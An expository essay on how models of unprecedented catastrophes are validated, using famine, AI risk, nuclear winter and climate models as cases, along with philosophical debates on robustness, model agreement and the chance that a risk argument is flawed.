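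The scores also depend heavily on judgement. The final trust would be 0.07 if the importance of the last test were 10, but about 9 if it were 1. Sornette and colleagues argue that 1 would be unrealistic because faults are so central to earthquakes, and they are surely right. But experts on a less familiar subject could easily disagree that much about a test's importance, and the range of possible scores widens with every test.

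Sornette and colleagues intend failures to count for more than successes, because a reputation is slow to build and quick to lose. This is reasonable if the failed test was sound, but the formula can be too harsh. They also give quantum mechanics, one of the most successful theories in physics, a score of about 1,400 after seven tests. One failure as bad as the earthquake model's would cut that to about 0.6, below its starting value. Physicists who got such a result would suspect the experiment long before giving up the theory.

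### Choosing tests that separate rival models

If two models predict different outcomes for a catastrophe, we can calculate how useful a test would be without guessing its importance. Suppose a second group also models the halved harvest. In the first group's model, governments ban exports as food runs short, and countries that depend on imports starve. In the second, trade continues and spreads the shortage more evenly. In ordinary years, though, governments have little reason to ban exports, so the models give similar forecasts.

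An ordinary test might be whether next year's grain price stays within a certain range. The first model gives this a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.8. If the price does stay within the range, both models pass, and the result favours the first by only $0.9/0.8$, or 1.125 to 1. After ten such passes, the evidence favours the first model by

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.8}\right)^{10} \approx 3.2$$

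Now suppose the harvest fails in a country that exports a lot of grain. The test is whether the world price doubles, which has a probability of 0.9 under the first model and 0.2 under the second. If the price doubles, the result favours the first model by $0.9/0.2$, or 4.5 to 1. It would take thirteen ordinary passes to favour it by as much. If the price doesn't double, the result favours the second model by $0.8/0.1$, or 8 to 1.

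Even 3.2 to 1 probably overstates the evidence from the ten ordinary years. The calculation assumes each year is independent evidence, but if the years all come from one calm decade, they partly repeat the same test.

Passing many tests is weak evidence for a model if its rivals would have passed them too. Before collecting data, researchers should run the competing models on every feasible test and identify those where the forecasts differ most. The best test will often be a smaller crisis that involves the disputed mechanism, even if its records are worse than those for ordinary years. Researchers test nuclear winter models on smoke from large wildfires for much the same reason.

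Even if the evidence favours the first model over the second, the first may still be wrong, and a third might fit better than either. Governments that ban exports after one country's harvest fails might also cooperate, or go to war, if the whole world's harvest fell by half. And if experts initially thought the second model ten times as likely as the first, evidence favouring the first by 4.5 to 1 would still leave the second about 2.2 times as likely.

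### Validating models of AI risk

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, shows how much these methods can establish in a new field. There are no records of the AI catastrophes that these models describe, and few near misses are well documented. Modellers can't validate a risk model without comparing it with outcomes, but the model is meant to help prevent those outcomes. The experts didn't resolve this dilemma, but they suggested several partial checks.

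Researchers can test part of a risk model with a randomised controlled trial. For example, they give some novice hackers access to an AI system and others none, then count how many in each group complete a task. They can then compare the difference between the groups with the model's estimate before adding the new data to the model.

Such trials need to be fairly large. Suppose a risk model assumes that an AI system raises a novice's chance of completing one step of an attack from 10% to 20%. A trial with 100 people in each group would measure the increase only to within about ten percentage points either way, so it could barely distinguish the assumed effect from no effect. With 400 in each group, the margin would be about five points. Even a precise trial would cover just one step and one kind of attacker. But trials may become the only way to measure what people can do without AI, because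 real attackers increasingly use AI in ways that leave no clear trace.

Modellers can also check whether their conclusions are stable. If a large change in an input barely affects the estimated risk, an error in that input matters less. Modellers can rank the inputs by importance using Shapley values, which measure how much each input contributes to the result, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. If the ranking stays the same when different experts supply the estimates, the model is at least internally coherent. It may still be wrong about the world, because a model that leaves out the most important route to disaster could produce a stable ranking of the less important ones.

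The experts considered it more practical to keep track of a model's assumptions. For each parameter, modellers would record what they assumed, the evidence for it and how confident they were, so that they could see which assumptions new information affected. The experts did not agree on how often to update a model, but they generally wanted updates after important events, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack, and not only on a fixed schedule. Updating after such events seems right for a fast-moving field, but keeping a record does not help with assumptions that the modellers never noticed they were making.

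The standard of evidence also depends on how people will use the model. Most AI risk models cover only some of the ways a disaster could happen, so the workshop report suggests that many of their estimates are lower bounds. A lower bound can be enough to show that a danger deserves attention or to compare precautions, but it can't show that a system is safe, because the missing scenarios might account for most of the risk. A regulator setting a safety limit needs an upper bound, which is much harder to validate.

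Some participants thought that AI developers should have to produce at least the basic risk models, and that outside evaluators should use independent information to check, challenge and extend them. An organisation that sells services to a developer shouldn't later audit the same developer's model. The report also recommends research into assigning evaluators at random, which would stop developers from choosing lenient ones. Large government and commercial software projects often require independent checks, but Rykiel noted in 1996 that ecologists had no institutions for checking one another's simulations in this way.

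Evaluators need access to detailed attack scenarios, which could also help attackers. The workshop report therefore proposes giving trusted technical bodies the details while publishing only the broader findings. It also suggests legal protection for people who disclose a danger in good faith before anyone has found a way to prevent it. These arrangements would help evaluators find mistakes, but other researchers still couldn't repeat the tests and would have to trust the evaluator instead of the developer.

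## Nuclear winter models and the fires that partly test them

Nuclear winter is the cooling that could follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight for months or years. Most research on it is public, so rival laboratories have been able to rerun one another's scenarios. Researchers can also compare parts of their models with real fires and volcanic eruptions.

### From warheads to famine

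A nuclear winter model takes a war as given, without estimating how likely it is, and works out the consequences in steps.

| Link | What goes in | Common idealization | What can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and targets | Number, size and aim points of warheads | A fixed list, such as 100 small bombs on crowded cities | War games, at best |
| Fuel | Combustible material per square metre | Fuel is proportional to population | Surveys of buildings |
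| Fire behaviour | Fuel, wind, humidity, rubble | Every explosion starts a firestorm | Wartime and modern city fires |
| Soot produced | Fuel burned, soot per kilogram | One average yield for all materials | Burn experiments, aircraft measurements |
| Height reached | Heat of the fire, moisture, wind | The modeller chooses the height | Oil-well fires and wildfires |
| Time aloft | Size and make-up of particles | The smoke is pure soot | Wildfire smoke, volcanic particles |
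| Cooling | Soot in the atmosphere | Particles have simple shapes | Volcanic eruptions |
| Crop loss | Light, temperature, rain | Farmers keep planting the same crops | Bad harvests, shaded plots |
| Famine | Food available in each country | Trade stops | Past food crises |

The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) uses a formula from research on burning vegetation to connect fuel, fire and soot:

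$$E = A \times F \times C \times e$$

$E$ is the smoke or soot emitted, $A$ the area burned, $F$ the fuel per square metre, $C$ the fraction of the fuel that burns, and $e$ the smoke or soot from each kilogram burned.

In 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published *Nuclear winter*, usually called the TTAPS paper after their initials. They assumed that 230,000 square kilometres of urban and suburban land would burn, with 30 kilograms of fuel per square metre. Half the fuel would burn, and 3.4% of that would become smoke:

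$$2.3\times10^{11} \times 30 \times 0.5 \times 0.034 \approx 1.2\times10^{11}\ \text{kg}$$

This is nearly 120 million tonnes, just over half of their total of 225 million. About 70 million tonnes of the total was soot, the black carbon that absorbs sunlight, and the rest was organic material.

Halving any input halves the estimate, and none of the inputs is well known. A 1991 inventory estimated the average fuel load in American cities at 14 to 21 kilograms per square metre. SCOPE, an international scientific committee on the environment, warned in 1986 that the uncertainties were "very great" even for a single large urban fire.

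The soot yield, $e$, varies even more. Toon and colleagues used 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel in 2019. According to the National Academies, a recent review recommends 7.7 grams for burning buildings, and forest fires produce about 0.5. Bryner and Mulholland (1991), in *Smoke Emission and Burning Rates*, burned stacks of wood, some with plastic and gypsum added, and found that the plastic alone could account for the smoke from the mixed stacks. The amount of plastic in a city may therefore matter as much as the total fuel.

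Most climate studies also assume that every explosion starts a firestorm, a mass fire that draws in air from all sides and burns almost everything. A 1965 analysis of wartime fires concluded that a firestorm needs at least 39 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half the buildings alight at once, light winds and a burning area of more than 1.3 square kilometres. The average American city has too little fuel to meet the first condition, though many city centres have enough. The 39-kilogram threshold is the estimate for Hiroshima, which had the least fuel of the known firestorms. Nagasaki's fire covered about a quarter of the area of Hiroshima's, possibly because hills shielded part of the city and there was less to burn. The National Academies committee knew of no climate study that had applied these conditions, and it thought it unlikely that every explosion would start a mass fire.

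### Four decades of estimates

For a war of several thousand megatons, the TTAPS paper estimated that average daylight could fall to a few percent of normal and that land temperatures could reach −15 to −25°C. The calculation used annual average sunlight and treated land and ocean separately, as Turco, Toon and colleagues explain in their 1990 review, *Climate and Smoke*. It therefore left out the sea's warmth, some of which would reach real coastlines. Three-dimensional simulations later in the 1980s gave milder results, and in 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider suggested "nuclear fall" as a better name.

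Interest revived in 2007, when Toon, Alan Robock and others modelled a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. The bombs' combined explosive power was 1.5 megatons, less than a thousandth of that in a typical TTAPS war. Yet in the model, 5 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere cooled the world by about 1.25°C for several years. Such a small war can have a large effect in these models because the soot gets so high. TTAPS had put only about 3.5 million of its 46 million tonnes of urban soot in the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather. The newer models placed all 5 million tonnes just below the stratosphere, where sunlight warmed the soot and made it rise further, a process called self-lofting.

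In *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia*, Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019) simulated the effects of 150 million tonnes of soot. Average global temperature fell by more than 8°C in both their model and an older one. This agreement supports the cooling calculation, but not the figure of 150 million tonnes, which was an input to both models.

An error in the estimated amount of soot also matters less in a war that large. The share of sunlight that gets through a layer of smoke is roughly $e^{-d}$, where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms and $d$, the optical depth, is proportional to the amount of smoke. If $d$ is 0.1, the smoke blocks 9.5% of the light, and halving the smoke reduces this to 4.9%. If $d$ is 5, the smoke blocks 99.3%, and halving it still leaves 91.8% blocked.

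Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine*, extended the chain to crops, livestock and fishing. They estimated that by the end of the second year, about 255 million people would be without food for 5 million tonnes of soot, 2.1 billion for 37 million tonnes (a larger war between India and Pakistan), and 5.3 billion for 150 million tonnes. They assumed that international trade would stop and that each country would give some people enough food to survive and others none.

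In the two smaller cases, each million tonnes of soot leaves another 50 to 60 million people without food. An error in the soot yield that a fire scientist would consider minor can therefore change the estimated death toll by hundreds of millions. The trade assumption raises the estimate for countries that import food, though a war could also disrupt supplies of fuel and fertiliser.

Researchers can test crop models only against past harvest losses, which are smaller than those the models predict after a nuclear war. Jägermeyr and colleagues (2020) found that 5 million tonnes of soot would cut the world's harvest of major crops by about 12% in the worst year, four times the largest drop on record. Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, estimated that maize production would fall by 7% with 5 million tonnes of soot and by 80% with 150 million. Faster-maturing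 varieties would recover some of the loss if farmers could get the seed. Agricultural scientists have mostly studied gradual warming, and the National Academies caution that reversing those results won't predict the effects of sudden cooling.

### Volcanoes and burning oil wells

Before modelling a nuclear war, several of the TTAPS scientists had calculated how much the Earth should cool after a large volcanic eruption. In his magazine article *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983) reports that the calculated cooling was usually a fraction of a degree and agreed well with measurements.

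Volcanic eruptions test how the climate responds when particles block sunlight, and how long particles stay in the stratosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo increased the particles there at least tenfold, and the world cooled by about half a degree. But Coupe and colleagues simulated cooling at least sixteen times as large, enough to spread snow and ice over land that normally has none. Volcanic particles also mostly reflect sunlight, while soot absorbs it, so eruptions can't test self-lofting. They also can't show how cities burn.

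The 1991 Gulf War tested a public forecast by Sagan and others, who warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming in much of Asia. Iraqi forces set more than 600 wells alight, and the last of them burned until November. It was dark at noon in parts of the Persian Gulf, and temperatures there dropped by several degrees, but Asia's harvests were unaffected. In *The Demon-Haunted World*, Sagan later listed the forecast among his own mistakes.

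*Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* (Hobbs and Radke, 1992) explains the result using aircraft measurements. The fires produced fewer particles than scientists had expected, and the smoke was less black. It also didn't rise as high or stay in the atmosphere as long as forecast.

The measurements also show that a fuel's soot yield depends heavily on how it burns. The fires burned about 4.6 million barrels of oil a day, or roughly 630,000 tonnes, and produced 3,400 tonnes of soot a day, about 5 grams per kilogram of oil. Studies of oil burning on the sea after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill found yields of 39 and 53 grams per kilogram.

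The Kuwait oil fires are weaker evidence about burning cities, because smoke from hundreds of separate wells spread over a wide area doesn't form one huge rising column as it does in a firestorm. The failed forecast for Kuwait shows that leading researchers could be overconfident about how high smoke would rise, but it doesn't show that smoke from a firestorm would stay low.

### Smoke that reached the stratosphere

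Wildfires later produced the lofting that hadn't occurred in Kuwait. In August 2017, fires in British Columbia created storm clouds that carried smoke to about 12 kilometres. *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere* (Yu et al., 2019) reports that the smoke climbed to 23 kilometres within two months and that satellites could detect it for more than eight months. According to the National Academies, smoke from the Australian fires of 2019–20 rose from 14 to about 30 kilometres in three months, and some reached 35.

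These observations are good evidence for self-lofting, which researchers had predicted in the 1980s, but weaker evidence for its predicted speed. Yu and colleagues estimated that soot made up 2% of the Canadian smoke by finding the value that made their model match the observed rise. This calibrated the model as well as testing it. Modellers of the Australian smoke needed a similar value, 2% to 2.5%, so the adjustment was at least consistent.

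Smoke from the Canadian fires also stayed in the stratosphere for 40% less time than a standard model predicted, probably because sunlight and ozone broke down its organic material, a process missing from the model. Many simulations of nuclear war leave out organic material and treat the smoke as pure soot, which would heat up and rise much faster. Smoke from a city would probably contain more soot than wildfire smoke does, but nobody knows how much more.

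The Australian fires also provide an estimate of the share of smoke that reaches the stratosphere. The National Academies committee estimated that the fires emitted 7.5 ± 5 million tonnes of particles, of which 1.1 ± 0.9 million reached the stratosphere. Dividing the central estimates gives 15%. The committee instead ran a Monte Carlo simulation and averaged the resulting ratios, which gave 28 ± 27%. This figure is higher because a few runs with very low emissions produce very high ratios. Either way, the uncertainty range barely excludes zero. The fires burned over several months and only some of them produced storm clouds, so the share for the most intense fires was probably higher.

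The wildfires also put far less soot into the stratosphere than the wars in the models. If 2.5% of the Australian smoke there was soot, it contained less than 30,000 tonnes. In the models, the smaller war, between India and Pakistan, produces nearly 200 times as much. The wildfires test whether smoke rises and how it ages, but not whether a bombed city would produce a similar plume, or what happens when the soot is thick enough to change the winds that carry it.

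### One war, two climates

In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory re-examined the same scenario, a war between India and Pakistan fought with 100 bombs. They simulated how the fire spread and the smoke rose instead of choosing the height of the soot in advance. When they placed 5 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere, their climate model produced cooling similar to Robock's. But in their fire simulations, most of the soot stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain and snow could remove it, and none of the resulting climate simulations produced a nuclear winter.

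The two groups therefore largely agree about what soot does once it is high in the atmosphere. They disagree mainly about how much gets there, rather than how much the fires emit, since the fires in the Los Alamos simulation produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot. Wildfires worldwide emit 2 to 4 million tonnes in an ordinary year without causing a global winter, because most of it stays low.

The soot totals are similar, but the amounts of fuel behind them are very different. Reisner and colleagues assumed, as a worst case, that all the carbon in the burned fuel became soot, so they needed only about 3.7 million tonnes of fuel. At Toon's yield of 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, 5 million tonnes of soot requires 250 million tonnes of fuel, nearly seventy times as much. Reisner's extreme soot yield made up for most of the difference in fuel when calculating soot, but burning less fuel still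 releases less heat, and a fire that releases less heat doesn't lift its smoke as high.

Robock, Toon and Bardeen replied in 2019 that the Los Alamos team had modelled an area with far too little to burn. The team had based its fuel estimate on part of Atlanta, which is much less crowded than the centre of a large Indian or Pakistani city. Another weakness is that the simulations covered a few hours at most, while the fire at Hiroshima reportedly burned for 4 to 12 hours.

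Reisner's team responded with new simulations using much more fuel. At 726 kilograms per square metre, more than four times a fire chief's estimate for Hamburg in 1943, they did get a firestorm. But only about a tenth of the fuel burned, apparently because oxygen couldn't reach the middle. Soot therefore doesn't increase in proportion to fuel per square metre. In a longer simulation, though, the fire might have burned inward and consumed much more.

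The team also compared its results with Hiroshima, where it estimated that the fire produced 20,000 tonnes of soot. Its worst-case simulation produced 37,000 tonnes per bomb, and the earlier climate studies had assumed about 62,000, a fifth of which was then removed by rain. The comparison is a weak test, because nobody measured the soot at Hiroshima, and a modern city contains more plastic and less wood.

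Wagman and colleagues (2020), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, varied the fuel and the weather in their simulations. Fires whose smoke rose 2 to 4 kilometres had a negligible effect on climate, while more intense fires put more smoke in the upper atmosphere and had larger effects. Smoke stayed much lower in dry air than in humid air, where water vapour condensing in the rising plume releases heat that can add several kilometres to the plume's height.

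They also found that soot disappeared sooner than in some earlier simulations. Soot in the stratosphere declines roughly exponentially, so the amount left after $t$ years is about $M_0 e^{-t/\tau}$, where $M_0$ is the starting amount and $\tau$ is the lifetime. According to the National Academies, 5 million tonnes of soot has a lifetime of 2 to 3 years in the Livermore group's model and about 8 years in another widely used model. After five years, 0.7 million tonnes would remain with a lifetime of 2.5 years, and 2.7 million with a lifetime of 8 years. Harvests might recover within a few years in the first case but not in the second.

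Wagman and colleagues' results clarify what evidence would help resolve the dispute. Both laboratories could be right about the fires they simulated. To find out which fires are more realistic, researchers need data that more detailed climate models won't provide: how much fuel the cities at risk contain, how much of it would burn under rubble, and how quickly.

### The 2025 National Academies study

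In 2021, Congress asked for an independent evaluation of how plausible nuclear wars would affect the atmosphere, excluding radioactive fallout (Ross, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, 2025). The National Academies published the evaluation in June 2025. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate how much cooling any particular war would cause, so the study does not prove either side of the dispute right.

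The committee proposed four war scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It criticised older studies for using tens of thousands of warheads or assuming that countries would fire their entire arsenals, and suggested that they would more likely fire about half. It concluded that scientists understand the climate fairly well but know much less about weapons use, fires, ecosystems and society.

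It found basic gaps in the research on fires. Researchers lack good maps of urban fuel, and their models of how fires spread through cities have had little validation. Rain and snow may remove much of the soot while it is still rising, but no one has measured this for soot from a nuclear explosion. Ozone studies leave out chlorine reactions on smoke particles, although observations after the Australian fires suggest that these reactions matter.

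The committee mainly recommends a series of comparisons in which several models receive the same inputs. Each comparison would cover one part of the chain and produce upper and lower bounds for the next part. This would show where models disagree and stop a group from getting a familiar answer through assumptions that cancel out, as nearly happened with the soot totals. But the models may share a mistake, so the proposed measurements of smoke from urban fires are at least as important.

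The National Academies say that uncertainty accumulates along the whole chain, but they don't rank their recommendations. Their findings seem to support some ranking. Better fuel data would improve the estimates of soot, heat and height, whereas a more accurate crop model would improve only the later steps.

At the study's launch, speakers urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the full range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. This is sensible for estimating what a typical war would do, but someone deciding how much food to store still needs the extreme cases, even if they are unlikely.

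The fire inputs remain a concern. In an August episode of the Fire Science Show (2026), a podcast for fire engineers, Stephen Welch discussed outdated inputs from Cold War research, the fuel in dense modern cities, and simulating soot production instead of taking yields from handbooks.

### Putting the tested links together

A simple but possibly misleading way to revise the soot estimates is to replace each doubtful assumption with a measurement and multiply. If the fires in the smaller war between India and Pakistan emit 5 million tonnes of soot at an assumed yield of 20 grams per kilogram, using the measured yield for buildings, 7.7 grams, reduces this to 1.9 million tonnes. If 28% of that reaches the stratosphere, as in the Australian estimate, about half a million tonnes gets there. The Australian range of 1% to 55% gives between 20,000 tonnes and just over a million.

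A calculation that combines the smoke yield of burning buildings with the lofting of burning forests would make the danger look much smaller, but the steps in a nuclear winter model aren't independent. A very hot city fire burns more of its fuel and sends its smoke higher than a fire smothered by rubble. As in a chain of probabilities, each number has to hold under the conditions that the earlier steps produce, and no measured fire has reproduced those conditions.

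Separate tests of the links, using eruptions and wildfires, strongly support the claim that several million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere would cool the world for years. They provide much less support for the claim that 100 bombs would put that much soot there. Measuring fuel, soot and smoke height in the same large urban fire would be more useful than measuring each in a different fire, because it would also test how they affect one another.

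## Agreement between models and the chance that all are wrong

Researchers who can't observe a catastrophe often rely on agreement between models instead. But models may agree only because they share an assumption. For example, the two nuclear winter models that Coupe and colleagues compared assumed the same amount of soot.

### Robustness analysis

A result is robust if it holds across models that make different assumptions. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins recommended looking for such results. A faithful model of an ecosystem might need a hundred linked equations and hundreds of measurements, many of which would take a lifetime each. Levins suggested using several simple models instead, so that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." The models would share a core biological assumption but simplify everything else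 in different ways. If they all gave the same result, it would probably come from the shared assumption.

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, gives an example from the standard model of predators and prey:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = rV - aVP, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = abVP - mP$$

Here $V$ is the number of prey, which multiply at rate $r$, and $P$ is the number of predators, which die at rate $m$. The other parameters are how easily predators catch prey ($a$) and how efficiently they turn their catch into offspring ($b$). Over time, the prey average $m/(ab)$ and the predators $r/a$. A pesticide that kills both lowers $r$ and raises $m$. If $r$ falls by a fifth and $m$ rises by half, the average number of predators falls by a fifth, but the average number of prey rises by half.

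The prey still gain relative to the predators if the modeller limits how large the prey population can grow or how much each predator can eat. Ecologists therefore have more reason to believe in the pesticide effect than in the model's endless cycles, which disappear when the prey population's growth is limited.

In 1993 Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that agreement between false models proves nothing by itself. If at least one model in a set is true, whatever they all imply must be true. But if every model is false, or nobody knows whether any is true, they could all imply something false. Scientists use robustness analysis because all their models are idealized, so they can't assume that one of them is true. Orzack and Sober also doubted that anyone could confirm a claim about the world by examining only models.

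Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that most models are partly true. The models share a core $C$ but make different simplifications, $V_1$, $V_2$ and so on. If $C$ implies the result when combined with each simplification, and the simplifications cover every possibility, then $C$ implies the result by itself. If they cover only some, the conclusion is less certain, but it becomes more credible as they cover more. Scientists use observation both to choose the core and to test its predictions.

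Weisberg replies that robustness analysis produces a conditional claim: if a system has the core structure and nothing interferes, it will show the result. The support for this claim comes from earlier evidence that the same kind of mathematics can represent such systems. To apply the claim to a particular system, scientists still have to show that the system has the core structure and that nothing interferes.

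These replies defend the method by limiting what it can show. If ten models of a halved grain harvest all assume that governments ban exports, and all predict famine, they support the claim that export bans would cause famine, but not the claim that governments would impose them. Weisberg suggests that if a varied enough set of models all contain some structure, the real system probably has it too. But this inference depends on why the modellers included the structure, since they may all have copied it from the same textbook.

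Replacing one doubtful assumption also leaves the others in place. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* notes that a robust result can still be false because every model shares a false component. Some defenders of robustness have appealed to the statistical independence of models, but *The epistemic value of independent lies* argues that models can't be independent in the way this requires.

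### How many climate models are there?

Research centres around the world run their climate models on the same scenarios for a series of comparisons called CMIP, and often give each model one vote. Parker (2024), in *Climate Science*, compares this with Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters are each more likely than not to be right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority vote of a large group is almost certain to be right. When each voter has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 73% of the time with 9 voters and 85% with 25. When each has only a 40% chance, the majority of 25 voters is right 15% of the time.

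Climate models are far from independent. One analysis found that the errors of 24 models in CMIP3, a round of model comparisons from the 2000s, were so similar that the models were equivalent to only about eight independent ones. *Climate Model Code Genealogy* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2023) groups models into 12 families by code ancestry. In a 2022 draft of the paper, three families supplied about 70% of the runs in the latest round, CMIP6, up from half in CMIP3. Research groups often adopt code because it is public or they have a licence for it, so a large family doesn't necessarily have better physics.

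Shared code ancestry can distort comparisons between generations of climate models. The average warming that models predict from a doubling of carbon dioxide rose by 0.47°C between CMIP5 and CMIP6. When Kuma and colleagues weighted the models by ancestry, the increase fell to 0.06°C in their draft. Most of the apparent change may therefore reflect which code families contributed more models. But the same weighting widened the gap between the two generations in how much heat the extra carbon dioxide traps, so ancestry isn't a complete explanation.

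Adding models can't remove a shared error. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all the models contain a mistake that makes them predict a drier region whatever the truth is. Then even if the region will get wetter, there is at least a 5% chance that every model predicts drying. Their agreement therefore can't raise the odds of drying over wetting by more than a factor of 20, however many models there are.

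The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, makes a rough allowance for such errors. By default, it fits a normal distribution to the models' projections and takes the middle 90%. It calls this range only "likely", meaning it has at least a 66% chance of containing the true value. In one scenario with moderate emissions, the range was 1.4 to 3.1°C of warming between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100.

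The allowance greatly raises the estimated chance of extreme outcomes. Taken literally, the fitted curve gives about a 1 in 2,800 chance of more than 4°C of warming. If the range has only a 66% chance of containing the true value, and the curve keeps its shape, the chance of exceeding 4°C is about 1 in 40. Parker asks why the IPCC lowers its confidence by one category instead of two. Lowering it by two, to 50%, would raise the chance of exceeding 4°C to about 1 in 12.

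Philosophers disagree about what agreement between climate models shows. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Parker concluded that agreement alone didn't make a prediction likely to be true. Corey Dethier replies that, unless there is evidence against this, it is reasonable to assume the models do better than chance on yes-or-no questions, because they use accepted physics and researchers test them extensively. *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (2015) defends agreement as evidence when the models share a cause, such as greenhouse gases, and independent evidence supports their other assumptions.

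The defence works well for twentieth-century warming, where researchers can compare the models with observations. It is weaker for conditions nobody has observed, because a model may have passed all its tests even though none of them covered the part that matters under those conditions.

Parker now suggests looking at agreement across many similar questions. Eight independent models that are each right 95% of the time would agree unanimously on about two-thirds of the questions. If each were right 60% of the time, they would all agree on less than 2%. Frequent unanimous agreement is therefore evidence against the models being mediocre. But eight models that were each wrong 95% of the time would agree just as often as the good ones, so researchers need some other reason to rule out the possibility that the models are usually wrong.

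### Averaging, and what it leaves out

Bayesian model averaging gives each model $M_k$ a weight equal to its probability given the data $D$, and uses these weights to average the models' predictions:

$$P(X \mid D) = \sum_k P(X \mid M_k, D)\,P(M_k \mid D)$$

One of the two models of the halved harvest assumes export bans, and the other assumes continued trade. A price rise after a smaller harvest failure was 4.5 times as likely under the first model as under the second. If analysts had started with equal weights, they would now give the models weights of 82% and 18%. If the first model gives an 80% chance of more than 50 million deaths and the second gives 10%, the weighted average is 67%.

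This is better than ignoring the less likely model, but the weights have to add up to 100% across the models on the list. If the true model isn't on the list, it gets no weight, however much data the analysts collect. Suppose the price rises tenfold, which the first model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the second 1 in 100,000. Most people would suspect that both models were wrong. But if the models start with equal weights, the formula gives the first a weight of 91%, because it compares them only with each other.

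Analysts can reserve some weight for "none of these models", but they then need a probability of disaster if none of the models is right. In the food example, reserving 10% would put the average between 61% and 71%, so that probability matters little. If the listed models had put the chance of disaster at one in a million, reserving 10% could put the average anywhere from about one in a million to one in ten.

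### Small errors in structure

A model with almost the right equations doesn't necessarily give almost the right probabilities. Roman Frigg, Seamus Bradley, Hailiang Du and Leonard Smith argued this in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014), using a made-up population of fish in a pond. Let $x$ be the population as a share of the largest possible one. The forecaster's model and the true rule for the next value are

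$$\text{model: } u = 4x(1-x), \qquad \text{truth: } 0.98u + 0.02u^2$$

In a single step, the model and the real population never differ by more than half a percentage point. But if the forecaster knows only that the population starts between 29.99% and 30.01%, then after eight steps the model puts it between 42% and 48% and gives no probability to the range it is really in, 32% to 37%.

An error in the model's structure is worse than ordinary chaos, in which small errors in the starting value grow quickly. A forecaster can allow for errors in the starting value by running the model from many starting values and reporting the spread of results. The fish forecaster has done this, but the whole spread is in the wrong place. Frigg and colleagues conclude that even a slight structural error in a nonlinear model may make its probabilities a poor basis for decisions.

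Lukas Nabergall, Alejandro Navas and Eric Winsberg replied in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2019) that such examples show only that small structural errors *can* ruin a forecast. The theorems that seem to support a general claim show that some similar equations behave differently, but not that most do or how soon the difference appears.

The reply seems right about models in general, but someone using a particular model needs to know whether it is one of the fragile ones. The fish forecaster would find out after a few steps. A modeller of an unprecedented catastrophe could make small changes to the equations and see whether the probabilities move much. If they do, nobody should trust them, but if they don't, that is reassuring only about the changes the modeller thought to try.

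In *Escape from Model-Land* (2019), Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith use "model-land" for the imaginary world in which the model is exactly right. They describe two ways out of it. One is to compare forecasts repeatedly with what happened, as weather forecasters can. Where no such record is possible, experts have to judge how the model might be wrong and include that judgement in the forecast, for example by stating the chance of an outcome unlike anything in the models. The IPCC does something similar when it lowers its confidence. Such judgements may be poor, but leaving them out amounts to assuming that the model can't be wrong.

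### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply this idea to reports that put the risk of a catastrophe extremely low. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the claim that the report's argument is sound. The report gives only $P(X \mid A)$, the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The chance that readers want is

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A)$$

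where $\neg A$ means that the argument is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and we think that even then the chance of catastrophe would be only 1 in 1,000. The total is

$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}$$

This is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If a refined calculation gave one in a trillion, the total would hardly change. Even a proof that the catastrophe is impossible would leave the total at one in a million, unless the proof also made a flaw less likely.

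For larger risks, the correction is too small to matter. If a report puts a risk at 10%, the same kind of adjustment might raise it to 10.001%. One might object that a flaw could just as easily mean the report overstates the risk, but Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher.

They divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. With $T$, $M$ and $C$ standing for each part being good enough, the chance that the whole argument is sound is

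$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C)$$

If each of the argument's three parts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the argument has about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. They prefer this division to the usual one between model and parameter uncertainty because the usual one leaves out errors in the background theory and unnoticed mistakes.

| Part | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| Theory | Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it from within. |
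| Model | In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers left out a reaction involving lithium-7. |
| Calculation | NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. |

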